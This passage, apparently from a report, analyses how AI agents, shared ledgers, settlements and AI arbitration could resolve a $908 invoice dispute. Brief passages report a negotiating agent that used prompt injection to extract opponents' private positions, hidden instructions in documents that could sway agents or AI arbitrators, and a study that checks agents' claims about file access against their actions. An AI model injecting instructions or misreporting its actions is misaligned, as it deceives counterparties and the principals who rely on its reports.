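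The stakes for buyers may have risen since then. TaxGuru's *Deemed Accepted, Denied Credit*, a contributed article, describes the system as mandatory from April 1, 2026, and reports that the portal blocks any claim above the credit in the statement. Also in April, the authorities released a tool that lets a business download its invoices, process them offline and upload its decisions. Software could easily do this work, but the risk is that it could accept a thousand invoices that nobody had checked.

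None of the three choices suits the $908 dispute. If the buyer's agent accepts the $12,000 invoice, it endorses a figure the buyer contests. Rejecting the invoice also rejects the $11,092 the buyer admits it owes, and marking it as pending only delays the decision. The buyer has no way to record that 940 units arrived at $11.80. A credit note for $908 would correct the total, but the supplier has to agree to issue one, so the companies must resolve the dispute before they can correct the shared record. If the agent does nothing, the buyer counts as having accepted the full invoice for tax purposes. That may not decide what the buyer owes, but the supplier would certainly cite it in the dispute.

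The European Union is moving in the same direction more slowly. Under its VAT in the Digital Age (ViDA) package, which member states adopted in March 2025, companies must issue electronic invoices for sales to businesses in other member states and report the data digitally to their tax authorities from July 1, 2030. Countries that already had domestic reporting systems have until January 2035 to make them comply. ViDA will give tax authorities better data for comparing what companies in different countries report, but the data will come from invoices, so if a supplier and a buyer both report 1,000 units, the authority will have no reason to ask whether 60 were missing from the delivery.

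### What agents would need from a shared record

The systems described so far were designed for conventional software and the staff who use it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) examines what a shared record would need to provide if agents made deals between companies. Its proposed design, Talea, stores the agents' messages as signed records. The paper starts from six requirements, which the table applies to the $908 case.

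| Requirement | Use in the $908 case |
|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | Either company can check whose account signed the price amendment. |
| Attributable record | Each count, offer and acceptance carries its author's signature. |
| Published formats | The carrier's software can read the entries without a special arrangement with each company. |
| Binding to exact content | The buyer's acceptance points to one version of the order, at $11.80 or at $12.00. |
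| Discovery and changing participation | An auditor who arrives later can find the earlier entries. |
| Controlled access and release | The supplier cannot see what the buyer pays other suppliers. |

The fourth requirement, which resembles Wang and colleagues' rule that companies confirm an exact text, would help most with the price dispute. But a valid signature only identifies an account and does not prove that its holder had authority to commit the company. Eberhardt and Habiba also point out that parties can interpret identical records differently. A supplier reading a shared record still would not have known whether "Net 30" meant calendar days or business days.

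Talea uses the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol supports the first five requirements, but it was built for public posts and cannot restrict who reads an individual record. Eberhardt and Habiba therefore had to design the confidentiality controls themselves.

In an invented case, an airline needs 300 rooms for stranded passengers and has a budget of 200,000 dirhams. Hotel A offers 120 rooms at 640 dirhams each, B offers 100 at 580, and C offers 80 at 650. The airline's planner needs to see every offer, but the hotels must not see each other's offers or learn how many rooms the airline still needs. A hotel that knew the airline was 80 rooms short late in the evening could raise its price. So each hotel gets a separate thread with the airline, and only the airline holds the record that links the three threads.

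Each hotel ends up with what it would have had if it and the airline had just exchanged signed messages. Eberhardt and Habiba attribute this to the hotels' rivalry, so changing the technology would not help. Walmart's ledger has the same structure. Each carrier has a private channel, and Walmart can see all of them.

Separate threads don't keep everything private either. When the airline asks A to accept 560 dirhams because B has offered 580, the counter-offer hints to A about B's price. Software can stop an agent from sending B's offer to A, but it can't remove the hint while the agent can choose the number. The airline could have a person set the price, limit how much each message may reveal, or replace bargaining with sealed bids under rules announced in advance.

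Eberhardt and Habiba did not test whether a shared record works better than direct exchange with equally good controls and logs, and they leave that comparison to a future experiment. They built a test version of the messaging but only wrote a specification for the commercial controls. They think a shared record might help inside one company, for instance when a finance or audit agent joins late and has to work out why the airline chose those hotels. However, a point-to-point system could keep the same evidence.

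The $908 dispute is a more promising case than the hotels in one respect, because the buyer, supplier and carrier are not competing for the same business and could agree to share everything about one delivery. The study did not examine this kind of cooperation. Until somebody does, two companies with a modest amount of trade could get much of the benefit by exchanging signed orders, amendments and receipts directly and each keeping copies.

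### When the shared count is wrong

The main objection is that a shared ledger keeps whatever count is entered, even a wrong one. Suppose the person who signed the carrier's receipt in the $908 case had instead made the entry in a shared ledger, again without counting. The record would show 50 cartons and 1,000 units. If only 47 cartons had arrived, the resulting invoice would include 60 units the buyer never got, and the buyer would overpay by $708 even at its own price of $11.80 per unit. Because every copy would show the same count, matching them would not reveal the error.

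Separate records let each company check the other's count, a benefit often overlooked in arguments for sharing. Suppose each company independently miscounts 5% of deliveries. With two records, the counts differ in at least 9.5% of deliveries, and both companies make the same mistake in at most 0.25%. With one record, the count is still wrong in 5% of deliveries, but there is no second count to reveal the errors. Moving to one record would end the disputes but leave at least twenty times as many errors undetected.

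A low dispute rate is therefore weak evidence of an accurate record, including in Walmart's case. According to slides about the project from Hyperledger, the open-source group whose software the ledger uses, overpayments made up 38% of transactions under the old system. Measuring overpayments again after the change would provide better evidence than another dispute rate.

Supporters reply that a good shared record moves the check earlier, when someone could still account for the 60 units. The driver and the buyer's receiving clerk would count the cartons together and both sign before the truck left. If they counted 47, the driver could search the truck at once, and the supplier could check its packing scans before anyone deleted them. If they counted 50 and the warehouse later had 47, the buyer would know to look in its own building.

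This is a good reply, but it depends on people doing the count. The person who signed for 50 cartons in the $908 case could have checked them but didn't, perhaps because the driver was in a hurry. A shared record could make this worse if the clerk's screen showed the supplier's figure, since confirming it would be easier than counting. The software should hide the expected number until the clerk has entered a count, and keep both figures if they differ.

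Sensors can replace some counting, depending on the fact in dispute. GPS is good evidence of when a truck arrived and how long it waited, and many of Walmart's freight charges depend on those facts. But GPS cannot show how many cartons were inside. Radio tags might, but only with more reliable readers than the retailers had in the Auburn study. So Walmart's success with freight bills may not carry over to disputes about the goods themselves.

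If the driver and the clerk still disagree after a recount, the shared record will contain two signed numbers. The companies will know what each person claimed and when, but they will need a precedence rule or a settlement to decide what the buyer owes.

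## Let the two agents settle the difference

In a settlement, the two agents agree on an amount and the buyer pays it. They need neither a governing record nor a shared one, and nobody has to establish how many cartons arrived or whether the price changed.

The main reason to let the agents settle is cost. To find the truth about the $908, someone would have to search the supplier's packing scans, question the person who signed the carrier's receipt, and find out whether anyone with authority at the buyer accepted the emailed price. A few hours of staff time at each company could use up much of the money in dispute. Companies also face many such differences. GSMA's *Transforming Accounts Payable and Accounts Receivable* (2026) quotes Adam Barbera, who runs the start-up Dost, as saying that error rates in manual invoice processing commonly exceed 10%. Barbera may be overstating the problem,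 but even at a 1% error rate, a company that handles 50,000 invoices a year would have 500 errors.

An article published by Financial Executives International argues that companies already put up with missed discounts and avoidable fees because improving any one payment is worth less than the attention it takes. The same is true of resolving a discrepancy of a few dollars. Delay also costs money, since the supplier is waiting to be paid. The two companies will probably trade again next month, and a buyer that fought hard over $908 may then need a favor from the supplier.

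Once the warehouse has mixed the units with other stock, it may be impossible to establish the truth. The two agents could then compromise, as the jury did in the barrel case, but without a trial.

### The bargaining range

Suppose both sides give the buyer an even chance of winning the whole $908, and a full dispute would cost each of them $150. The buyer can expect to win $454, or $304 after its costs, so it gains from any credit above $304. The supplier can expect to lose $454 and spend another $150, so it gains from any credit below $604. Both gain from any credit between $304 and $604, a range that is $300 wide because settling saves the two companies that much in combined dispute costs.

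More generally, the buyer's minimum is its estimated chance of winning times $908, minus its costs. The supplier's maximum is its estimate of the buyer's chance times $908, plus its own costs. They can settle if the minimum is below the maximum. If each side's costs are $150, they can settle when the buyer's estimate of its chance of winning is up to 33 percentage points higher than the supplier's.

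This treats the dispute as all or nothing, although the cartons and the price are separate questions. If each were decided by an independent coin toss, the average credit would be $457, so the simplification shifts the range by only $3.

| Situation | Buyer's minimum credit | Supplier's maximum credit | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances, costs of $150 each | $304 | $604 | $454 |
| Even chances, buyer's costs $50, supplier's $400 | $404 | $854 | $629 |
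| Even chances, buyer's costs $400, supplier's $50 | $54 | $504 | $279 |
| Even chances, costs of $5 each | $449 | $459 | $454 |
| Buyer thinks it has an 80% chance, supplier thinks 30%, costs of $150 each | $576 | $422 | No deal |

In the second row, a supplier with nobody to handle disputes would give up $175 more at the midpoint than in the first, although the evidence about the cartons is the same. Settlement favors the company that can better afford to keep arguing. If agents made disputes very cheap, as in the fourth row, the outcome might depend less on who could afford to fight, but the companies might also have less reason to settle. If $5 really bought a reliable answer, they should pay for it instead of settling.

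The situation in the last row could arise because each company has seen only its own evidence. If they exchanged the carrier's receipt, the email and the warehouse count, their estimates might become close enough for a deal.

Private information can block a settlement even when the supplier knows the odds. Suppose the buyer knows whether it would win, while the supplier knows only that half of such claims are good. A buyer with a good claim would refuse anything below $758, which is $908 less its costs. A buyer with a bad claim would take any credit at all. If the supplier offers everyone $758, it pays $758 per claim. If it offers nothing, buyers with bad claims drop them and each good claim costs the supplier $1,058, an average of $529 across all claims. The supplier therefore does better by offering nothing, and the buyers with the best evidence end up in a full dispute. Such a buyer should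 have its agent show the evidence at the start.

An agent may also reveal information that its principal wants to keep private. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes an MIT-led study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the high-performing agents got opponents to reveal their private positions by using prompt injection, planting instructions in a message for the other side's model to follow. If the supplier's agent revealed its $604 maximum, the buyer's agent could ask for $600.

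Warm agents also did consistently better than cold ones, and opponents routinely walked away from one built to be ruthless. The study was a competition, so it may not predict how agents would handle invoices. But in the first row of the table, a more skillful agent could move the credit by as much as $300 without knowing anything more about the delivery. A company can reduce the risk of leaking its limit by keeping it in a separate program that approves or refuses each offer and allows only a few attempts.

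Repeated settlements can also encourage false claims. If the supplier always concedes half of a claimed shortage, a buyer can gain $360 by falsely reporting 60 units missing at $12.00 each. If the supplier instead investigates one claim in ten at random and settles the rest, a false claim still brings an average of $324, so the penalty for a detected one would have to exceed $3,240 to deter it. Few suppliers could impose that on a large customer. A supplier could more realistically track each buyer's claims and investigate when they become unusually frequent.

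### Causa Prima and its fee

Causa Prima sells this kind of settlement. Maex Ament, Henrik Gebbing and Philip Stanislaus founded the company early in 2026. Ament had earlier founded Taulia, an invoicing and early-payment company that SAP later bought. Creandum led a first funding round of $10 million, and Base10 Partners led a second of $20 million, which Grigera Naón reported in October. The company then had 25 employees.

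Causa Prima puts buyers and suppliers on one network, where their agents deal with each other. The agents handle invoice disputes, internal approvals, payment terms and requests for early payment, according to Capital Riesgo's *Causa Prima raises $10 million in a round led by Creandum*, which cites the company. A supplier can give the buyer a discount in return for earlier payment.

It is hard to tell how much companies use the network for disputes. Heppel (2026), in *Causa Prima launches with €8.5 million pre-seed funding*, reported more than 3,000 active users in June. Sharedserviceslink's company profile, *Causa Prima*, lists more than 3,000 accounts. A single company could have many users or accounts, and neither figure shows how many disputes the agents have settled or how often people later reopened them.

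The claims about speed come from Causa Prima and its investors. Heppel reports the company's claim that agents can resolve in seconds a dispute that now takes weeks of email. *The agent-to-agent AI network for B2B finance*, on the website of its investor Creandum, makes the same claim. Nobody can recount 50 cartons in seconds, so agents could settle the $908 case that fast only by relying on evidence already on file or by agreeing on a number without knowing the count.

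Grigera Naón reports that Causa Prima takes a cut when its agents negotiate an early payment. A buyer is unlikely to pay a disputed invoice early, so the company probably earns nothing from that invoice while the dispute lasts. Each day of delay also reduces how early the payment can be. The fee therefore gives Causa Prima an interest in settling disputes quickly.

Ament's own estimate suggests the size of that interest. *Decades of Asynchronous AP and AR Workflows End Here* (2026), sharedserviceslink's notice for a webinar with Ament, puts the value of early payment at up to $6 million for every $1 billion a company spends. At that rate, it would be worth up to $72 on the supplier's $12,000 and about $67 on the buyer's $11,092. If Causa Prima takes a fixed share of that value, it gains at least twelve times as much from closing the dispute at the lower figure as it would gain by having the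 higher figure prevail instead. The operator has little reason to favor either company, but it has a reason to prefer a quick deal to a long inquiry.

Causa Prima's launch publicity does not address this incentive. *The Main AP Problem That AP Automation Cannot Solve* (2026), a sharedserviceslink notice for another webinar with Ament, comes closest to an answer. It suggests that agents could "align transaction data" before an invoice reaches the buyer's accounts staff. If the agents found the unrecorded price email before the supplier sent its invoice, they would prevent the argument over price, and the operator's interest in speed would do no harm there. But the price accounts for only about a fifth of the $908, and the rest depends on cartons that had not yet arrived. Causa Prima also needs both companies to stay on its network, so it has some reason to avoid deals that either would regret.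 But a company that loses $100 in a settlement nobody investigated may never find out. Customers could ask for a flat fee per invoice instead.

"Align" is also ambiguous. Two records can agree because someone found the mistake, or because someone changed one record to match the other.

### Settling the payment without changing the facts

A settlement determines what the buyer pays, but correcting a company's records of the cartons or the price requires evidence. If the agents settle on a credit of $454, the buyer pays $11,546. That would buy about 978 units at $11.80 or 962 at $12.00, but neither company claims that either number of units arrived.

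Suppose the buyer's agent raises the goods receipt to 978 with a plug entry, which is an entry made only to force two totals to match. The next stock count will come up 38 short if the warehouse has 940 units, or 22 over if it has 1,000. Either way, staff will have to look for the cause of an error that the agent created. This is error-smoothing, in which the records agree although nobody has found out what happened.

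Leaving the receipt at 940 units but charging the whole payment to stock overstates the unit cost at $12.28, which is more than either disputed price. An agent that later checked invoices against the last recorded cost might then accept $12.20 without question. The price dispute will also return with the next order unless the companies decide whether the amendment took effect.

The invoice is usually also a tax document. With a value added tax of 20%, the supplier would have charged $2,400 on its $12,000, and the buyer would normally have deducted the same amount. If the credit counts as a reduction in price, both companies need to adjust the tax by $90.80. If only one does, their tax records will disagree. Some tax authorities may treat a payment as compensation instead, so an accountant has to decide which applies.

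The companies can avoid most of these problems with a credit note marked as a settlement. The note would reduce the invoice by $454, list both counts and both prices, and state that the companies have not agreed on which are right. The buyer would keep 940 units worth $11,092 in its stock records and enter the other $454 it paid as a settlement cost. The supplier would keep its record of 1,000 units shipped and deduct $454 from its revenue.

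SAP's *Dispute Resolution Agent* recommends credit memos (credit notes) "to resolve the conflict and ensure financial accuracy". A credit note can clear the balance, but it makes the books accurate only if the reason on it is true. If the $454 note gave "quantity incorrect" as the reason, an auditor would conclude that the supplier had shipped too little. With the settlement label, the auditor could see that the companies had compromised and what remained in doubt.

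The label becomes more useful as settlements accumulate. Ten settlements involving the same warehouse would be a good reason to watch how its staff count, but if the notes were coded as short shipments, people would check the supplier's packing line instead. An honest note also protects any claim against the carrier. If three cartons disappeared from the truck, the claim would be much harder to prove if both companies had agreed in writing that 1,000 units arrived.

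### Whether the deal binds the companies

A settlement is usually a contract in which each side gives up the rest of its claim. In the United States, the main law on contracts between agents is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The supplier could not avoid a $454 credit just because its accountant never saw the deal.

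The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach and also covers changes to existing contracts. It has force only where a country enacts it. It treats an agent's action as that of the company using the agent, even if the result was unexpected, but any procedure the two companies have agreed on takes priority. They could agree, for example, that a credit above $500 binds neither of them until a person at each company confirms it.

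A binding settlement normally stands even if new evidence about the facts emerges later. If the missing cartons turn up in the buyer's warehouse a month later, the supplier probably cannot recover its $454 unless the buyer knew about them or misled the supplier. The law does, however, give some ways to undo a settlement if there was a mistake in making it.

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when electronic records are transmitted. Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, if two companies have agreed on a security procedure to detect these and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose each agent has to repeat the agreed credit back to the other, and a credit of $454 arrives as $4,540. If the supplier's agent does the check but the buyer's agent skips it, the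 supplier can cancel the mistaken credit.

Another rule in section 10 protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another company's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from it. An accountant who typed the wrong credit might qualify, but the rule does not help when two agents deal with each other and no individual made the error. The version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes leaves errors outside these two rules to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. A court would probably start there if the supplier's agent misread the contract and sent exactly the figure it had chosen.

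UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for such cases. A company cannot rely on an action by the other side's agent if the company knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. If the supplier's agent granted a credit of $9,080 in a dispute over $908, the buyer could hardly claim to have thought it intentional. A credit of $700 would also exceed the supplier's $604 maximum, but the buyer had no reason to know that maximum, so the supplier would probably have to honor the credit.

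Deciding whose knowledge counts can be difficult when nobody watched the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its price data, and B2C2's trading program made trades there at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority held that the trades were valid. Because the programs did only what their programmers had told them to, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found no plan to exploit a mistake. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw the prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

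The majority's approach suits language-model agents poorly. The people who set up such an agent may not know what credit it will propose in a particular dispute, so what they knew at the time may not help much in judging a $9,080 error. UNCITRAL's model law expressly covers systems that do not behave in a fixed way, but a country can adopt it without the rule on unexpected actions.

Companies can fill some of this gap by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, although the European Law Institute had not approved their May 2026 draft. For invoice disputes, two companies could write their own short clause. It could cap any credit at the amount in dispute and let either side cancel a settlement within two working days because of an arithmetic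 or data-entry error. A wrong guess about how many cartons arrived should not be grounds for cancelling, because the companies settled to avoid having to determine that number.

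## Leave the decision to people or an outside adjudicator

The fourth view is that agents shouldn't decide what the buyer pays, even if a contract lets the companies cancel a settlement over a typing error. An agent may find a discrepancy, gather the documents and report it. People at the two companies then choose whether to concede, and if neither side does, someone with no stake in the money decides.

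The argument for leaving the decision to people or an outside adjudicator is that each agent works for one of the parties. The buyer picks its agent, writes the instructions and controls which files the agent can open. In the $908 case, those files include the warehouse's count of 47 cartons but not the supplier's evidence on the price. If the agent ruled on the dispute, it would be judging its own principal's claim, mostly from that principal's evidence. Better models wouldn't fix this, just as the supplier wouldn't accept the buyer's accountant as judge, however good the accountant was. Having an agent on each side doesn't help much either, because the result can then depend on which company can better afford to keep arguing.

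An agent also has no money and nobody can sue it, so its principal bears the loss from a bad decision. Letting an agent concede gives others a reason to deceive it. If the supplier's agent can only report, a hidden instruction in the buyer's message might distort the report, but it can't make the agent issue a credit note.

The argument that agents are interested parties is strongest when somebody must choose which evidence to believe or what a contract means. It is weaker against an agent that only concedes its own principal's claims. Accounts clerks are interested parties too, and companies let them settle small disputes every day. A clerk who gives up $908 is giving away the employer's own money, which the employer is free to allow. The argument is also weak against agents that apply a precedence table, because the companies made the decision when they signed the table.

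### Agents raise flags and companies file

*ADRP*, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone, 2026), turns this division of labor into a procedure. Stone is from SwarmSync.AI, the company that would choose the pool of arbitrators. The draft covers deals between American businesses in which the buyer's payment stays in escrow until any dispute is over. Disputed transactions of up to $1,000 fall in a middle tier and larger ones in a top tier.

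An agent that notices something wrong can flag it by sending a short signed message to its principal. The flag is not binding, and only the principal can file a dispute, which requires a fee. For a $12,000 invoice, the principal has 14 days to act on the flag, compared with 72 hours in the middle tier. After that, the flag stays in the log, but the principal can no longer base a dispute on it. If nobody files a dispute, the seller gets the money.

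In the $908 case, the buyer's agent could flag both differences on Friday. Someone in purchasing would then have two weeks to find out whether a colleague had accepted the emailed price, and a phone call might settle that part of the dispute before any fee was due.

A company may also authorize a delegate to file for it. Stone's examples are a part-time general counsel and a compliance team, but the draft does not expressly require the delegate to be a person. Even with a human delegate, every flag would become a filing if the delegate approved them all without reading them.

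### Which disputes software can resolve

A signed log can prove what an agent did without proving that the buyer got what it ordered. Stone therefore says that arbitrators must decide disputes over quality, vague requirements or fitness for purpose, but must not handle disputes that software can resolve from the records, such as a broken signature or an expired authorization. Stone cites figures from Kleros, a decentralized arbitration service, in which about 40% of cases were about unclear terms rather than whether somebody had acted.

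The price dispute would go to arbitrators, since it depends on whether an email changed the order. The dispute over the missing cartons is harder to classify, because whether 47 or 50 arrived is a question of fact rather than interpretation, yet software can't determine the number from signatures. If the order included a machine-readable check for 1,000 units, the buyer could report that the delivery had failed it, and arbitrators would hear the case.

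However, Stone also assigns software the cases in which third-party data contradicts a signed record. If the carrier's receipt counted as such data, software would accept the figure of 50 cartons even though the carrier hadn't counted them, and no arbitrator would hear the buyer's side. An April version assigned every dispute of fact to software. The September version drops that rule, and Stone warns that parties will try to file disputes under whichever category suits them.

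The draft also lacks the program that would decide the software cases. Its published algorithm checks signatures and dates, then carries out a verdict that an arbitrator has already signed. Any two companies that run it should get the same payment instruction.

### A $1,000 fee to dispute $908

The filing fee is 10% of the transaction's value, regardless of how much is in dispute. In the top tier, the minimum is $50 and the maximum is $1,000. Ten percent of $12,000 is $1,200, so the buyer would pay the $1,000 maximum to dispute $908.

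The buyer gets the fee back if it wins. If it loses, it forfeits half the fee when it brought new evidence and the whole fee when the claim was frivolous. The arbitrators receive 2% of the transaction, or $240 here, from the losing side's escrow.

A partial win could cost more than it brings in. In Stone's example, a buyer orders a $250 hotel booking in "Portland" without naming the state, and the agent books Maine when the buyer wanted Oregon. The arbitrators return $175, which seems generous given the incomplete order. Because the buyer didn't recover the full amount, Stone classifies the result as a loss with new evidence, and the buyer forfeits half its $25 fee.

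If a panel in the $908 case accepted the buyer's count but the supplier's price, the buyer would owe $11,280. It would recover $720 but forfeit $500. If the same classification also made it the losing side for the arbitrators' pay, it would end up $20 worse off than if it had paid the invoice in full.

Disputes over middle-tier transactions go to a panel of AI arbitrators, which has four hours to rule. For transactions above $1,000, the panel is human and has 24 hours. A random draw picks the arbitrators, so neither company can choose a friendly one. The $1,000 limit applies to the whole transaction, so the $908 dispute would go to the human panel. If Stone based both the limit and the fee on the disputed amount, the dispute would go to the AI panel for $90.80, a more sensible price.

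Stone also suggests capping each company's filings at 0.5% of its transactions over the previous 30 days to prevent harassment. A company with 50,000 invoices a year could file about 250 disputes, enough to cover half of the 500 errors it would have at a 1% error rate. A small supplier with 100 transactions in a month would have a limit of 0.5 filings, so it could not file at all unless the operator rounds up.

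A ruling under the draft never alters the record it overrides. The arbitrators sign a new entry that contains the hash of the original record, and payment software follows the latest valid ruling. If a panel found that 1,000 units had arrived, the buyer's count of 940 would stay in the log beside the ruling that rejected it. An auditor could see both, and nobody would need a plug entry. A false date could put one ruling ahead of another, so Stone proposes timestamps from several authorities.

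### When the arbitrators miss their deadline

The draft is inconsistent about what happens if the panel doesn't rule in time. Its table of parameters lists a refund to the buyer, but in the text Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow and reassigning the case, and allows an automatic refund only if the companies have explicitly agreed to one. Stone's April version made the refund compulsory, so the table row is probably left over from that version.

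The default decides every case the arbitrators don't reach, whatever the evidence. If the whole invoice is in escrow, a refund returns $12,000 to a buyer that has at least 940 units in its warehouse. If arbitrators missed 5% of their deadlines, the level above which Stone would enlarge the pool, an automatic refund would be worth an average of $600 per case to the buyer, in a dispute over $908.

It would also give the buyer a reason to slow the panel down, for instance by burying it in documents. Stone's text mentions attacks that knock the service offline. Paying the supplier by default would give the supplier the same reason to delay. Holding the money avoids both problems, although the supplier has to wait for it.

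If only the disputed $908 is in escrow, a 5% chance of a refund is worth about $45. Whatever the sum, companies should write the default into their contract. Otherwise one company's programmers might implement the refund described in the table while the other's implement the reassignment described in the text.

### Letting agents file for themselves

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) lets an agent file a claim directly against another company, whose agent can answer it. The panel that decides the claim may include AI and human members. In a sample filing, an agent claims $5,000 because a service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. This kind of claim is well suited to automation because both companies can measure the delay and may already have agreed on a formula for the damages, so a person's approval would add little.

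This is dangerous when the agreed rules let the service issue a default judgment if the other side doesn't respond in time. A supplier's agent could file a claim over the $908, the buyer's agent could misfile the notice, and the buyer could lose before anyone at either company knew of the dispute. Under Stone's procedure, someone with authority should at least have approved the claim.

Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. Each comes from a vendor with a dispute service to promote, and the IETF has endorsed neither. The IETF lists Stone's draft, which expires on March 8, 2027, as an active individual submission with no responsible area director. Kotecha's draft expired on April 17, 2026.

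There is little evidence that this approach has been used in practice. Kotecha, of the company Consulate, names its service as the first production deployment but gives no results. The draft's registry entry for an AI arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases is only an example of the format. Stone requires a 90-day pilot before general release, partly to learn whether companies will write requirements clear enough for software to check.

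### The $908 case before the American Arbitration Association

The American Arbitration Association, an established arbitration body, now offers something similar, with a person making the final decision. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system trained on the association's past construction awards, and its *AI Arbitrator* now lists commercial cases as well. Disputes must involve two parties and rely on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use the system, so the $908 case could qualify.

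The AI summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summaries. It selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster and drafts an award. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final version.

Suppose the buyer has paid $11,092 and the supplier claims the other $908. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) would give the companies the following timetable if they used all the time allowed.

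| Step | Latest business day | In the $908 case |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier files and pays $2,500 | 0 | Claims the unpaid $908 |
| Buyer agrees and responds | 10 | Denies owing anything more |
| Supplier sends evidence | 20 | Carrier's receipt, packing scans if they survive, price email |
| Buyer sends evidence | 30 | Warehouse count, its version of the order |
| Supplier replies | 40 | Challenges how the warehouse counted |
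| Both comment on the AI's summaries | No fixed length in the rules | Correct any misreading of the email or the count |
| Arbitrator issues the award | 5 business days after the comment deadline | Decides whether the buyer owes any of the $908 |

That is nine weeks plus the comment stage. Each company can also request five extra business days in each submission period, which would add three weeks if both did so for their own submissions.

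If the arbitrator accepts the carrier's receipt but finds that nobody agreed to the new price, the buyer owes $11,800 and the supplier recovers $708. The arbitrator can order one side to pay the other's costs. Without such an order, the supplier loses $1,592 even if it wins the full $908. If the loser always pays the fee and the result is all or nothing, the supplier needs about a 73% chance of winning to break even, before counting its staff's time. The association refunds the fee only if the buyer refuses to use the system. If the buyer refuses and the contract requires arbitration by the association, the case moves to the association's ordinary procedure.

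A single $908 dispute is therefore a poor candidate. But the fee doesn't rise with the amount claimed, and it covers a claimant's "claim(s)", so a supplier might be able to combine twenty such disputes with the same buyer for $125 each. The supplier would have to hold the first dispute until the twentieth arose, and evidence about cartons deteriorates over time.

The association says the system costs 35–45% less and takes 20–25% less time than its usual process. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a May note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the same percentages but reports that the system had issued no awards as of March, partly because both sides must consent. The figures therefore probably began as projections. The association now describes similar numbers for construction disputes as early results, but doesn't say how many cases they come from.

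### What an adjudicator can know

An outside adjudicator sees evidence from both companies, which perhaps neither agent has seen in full. That could be enough to settle the disagreement about the price, because it depends on documents.

The arbitrator may be unable to establish how many units arrived in the cartons. Under the association's rules, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the companies submit and don't visit the warehouse. By the time the award is due, it will be too late for a recount and the supplier's packing scans may be gone, so the arbitrator may have to decide who pays by applying the burden of proof.

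This is a good reason to let agents detect and document disputes even if they decide nothing. If the buyer's agent flags the shortage while the cartons are still sealed, somebody can recount them. The companies could also use expert determination, which Kotecha's protocol supports. An expert finds the facts and applies a formula agreed beforehand. An expert who could reach the warehouse within two days would be more useful than three arbitrators reading documents two months later. For $908, the expert would have to be local and cheap, perhaps an inspector who already visits the site.

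### AI arbitrators with the same faults

AI panels are the most promising answer to the cost problem, but they have some of the same faults that led people to take the decision away from agents. A panel doesn't represent either party, so it avoids the agents' conflict of interest. It can still misread an email the same way the agents did, particularly if it runs on the same model. It also relies on documents from the parties, which could contain hidden instructions.

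Adding arbitrators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each member of a five-member AI panel gets one case in ten wrong, and overturning a record takes four votes, as in Stone's draft. At least four members will be wrong together in about one case in 2,200 if their mistakes are independent, but in one case in ten if all five make identical mistakes. Stone recommends drawing arbitrators from different operators and model providers, which should help, although models from different companies may still share some errors.

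Stone would also require arbitrators to cite earlier rulings on similar contracts or explain why they differ. This makes results more predictable, but a panel that misread a standard price clause could pass its mistake on to many later cases.

The usual safeguard is a final review by a person, though how well reviewers perform is a separate question. The law is starting to require that person to do more than sign off. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported that California was moving toward banning arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

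A losing company may struggle to show that this happened. In the American Arbitration Association's process, the parties see the AI's summaries of the case but not its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the buyer lost the $908, it could not compare the draft with the final award to see whether the arbitrator had changed anything.

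## Can an agent find out which record is right?

An arbitrator can decide only on the evidence it receives, and in the $908 case the companies' agents would gather most of it. How capable the agents need to be depends on how the dispute is decided. If a precedence table settles it, an agent only has to find the governing record and read it correctly. If an outside adjudicator decides, the agent must notice the discrepancy and save the evidence, but its principal can win even if the agent is wrong about the cartons.

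Agents that settle a dispute themselves need more skill because they bargain from their own estimates of who would win. An agent that misread the evidence could refuse a fair offer or pay for a false claim.

### Agents with separate files

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent can find out which record is right. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in which agents worked for different principals. Each agent had its own sealed-off environment, with private documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6.

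Almost half the scenarios were legal work, in which the agents had a common goal. In 58 others, which covered commerce and contract negotiation, the agents' principals had conflicting interests. None of the eight kinds of scenario was invoice reconciliation.

The researchers scored each run on what happened in each agent's environment, whether the final document or database was correct, and how each agent behaved in its messages. This let them compare an agent's claim that it had no access to a file with what it had actually tried.

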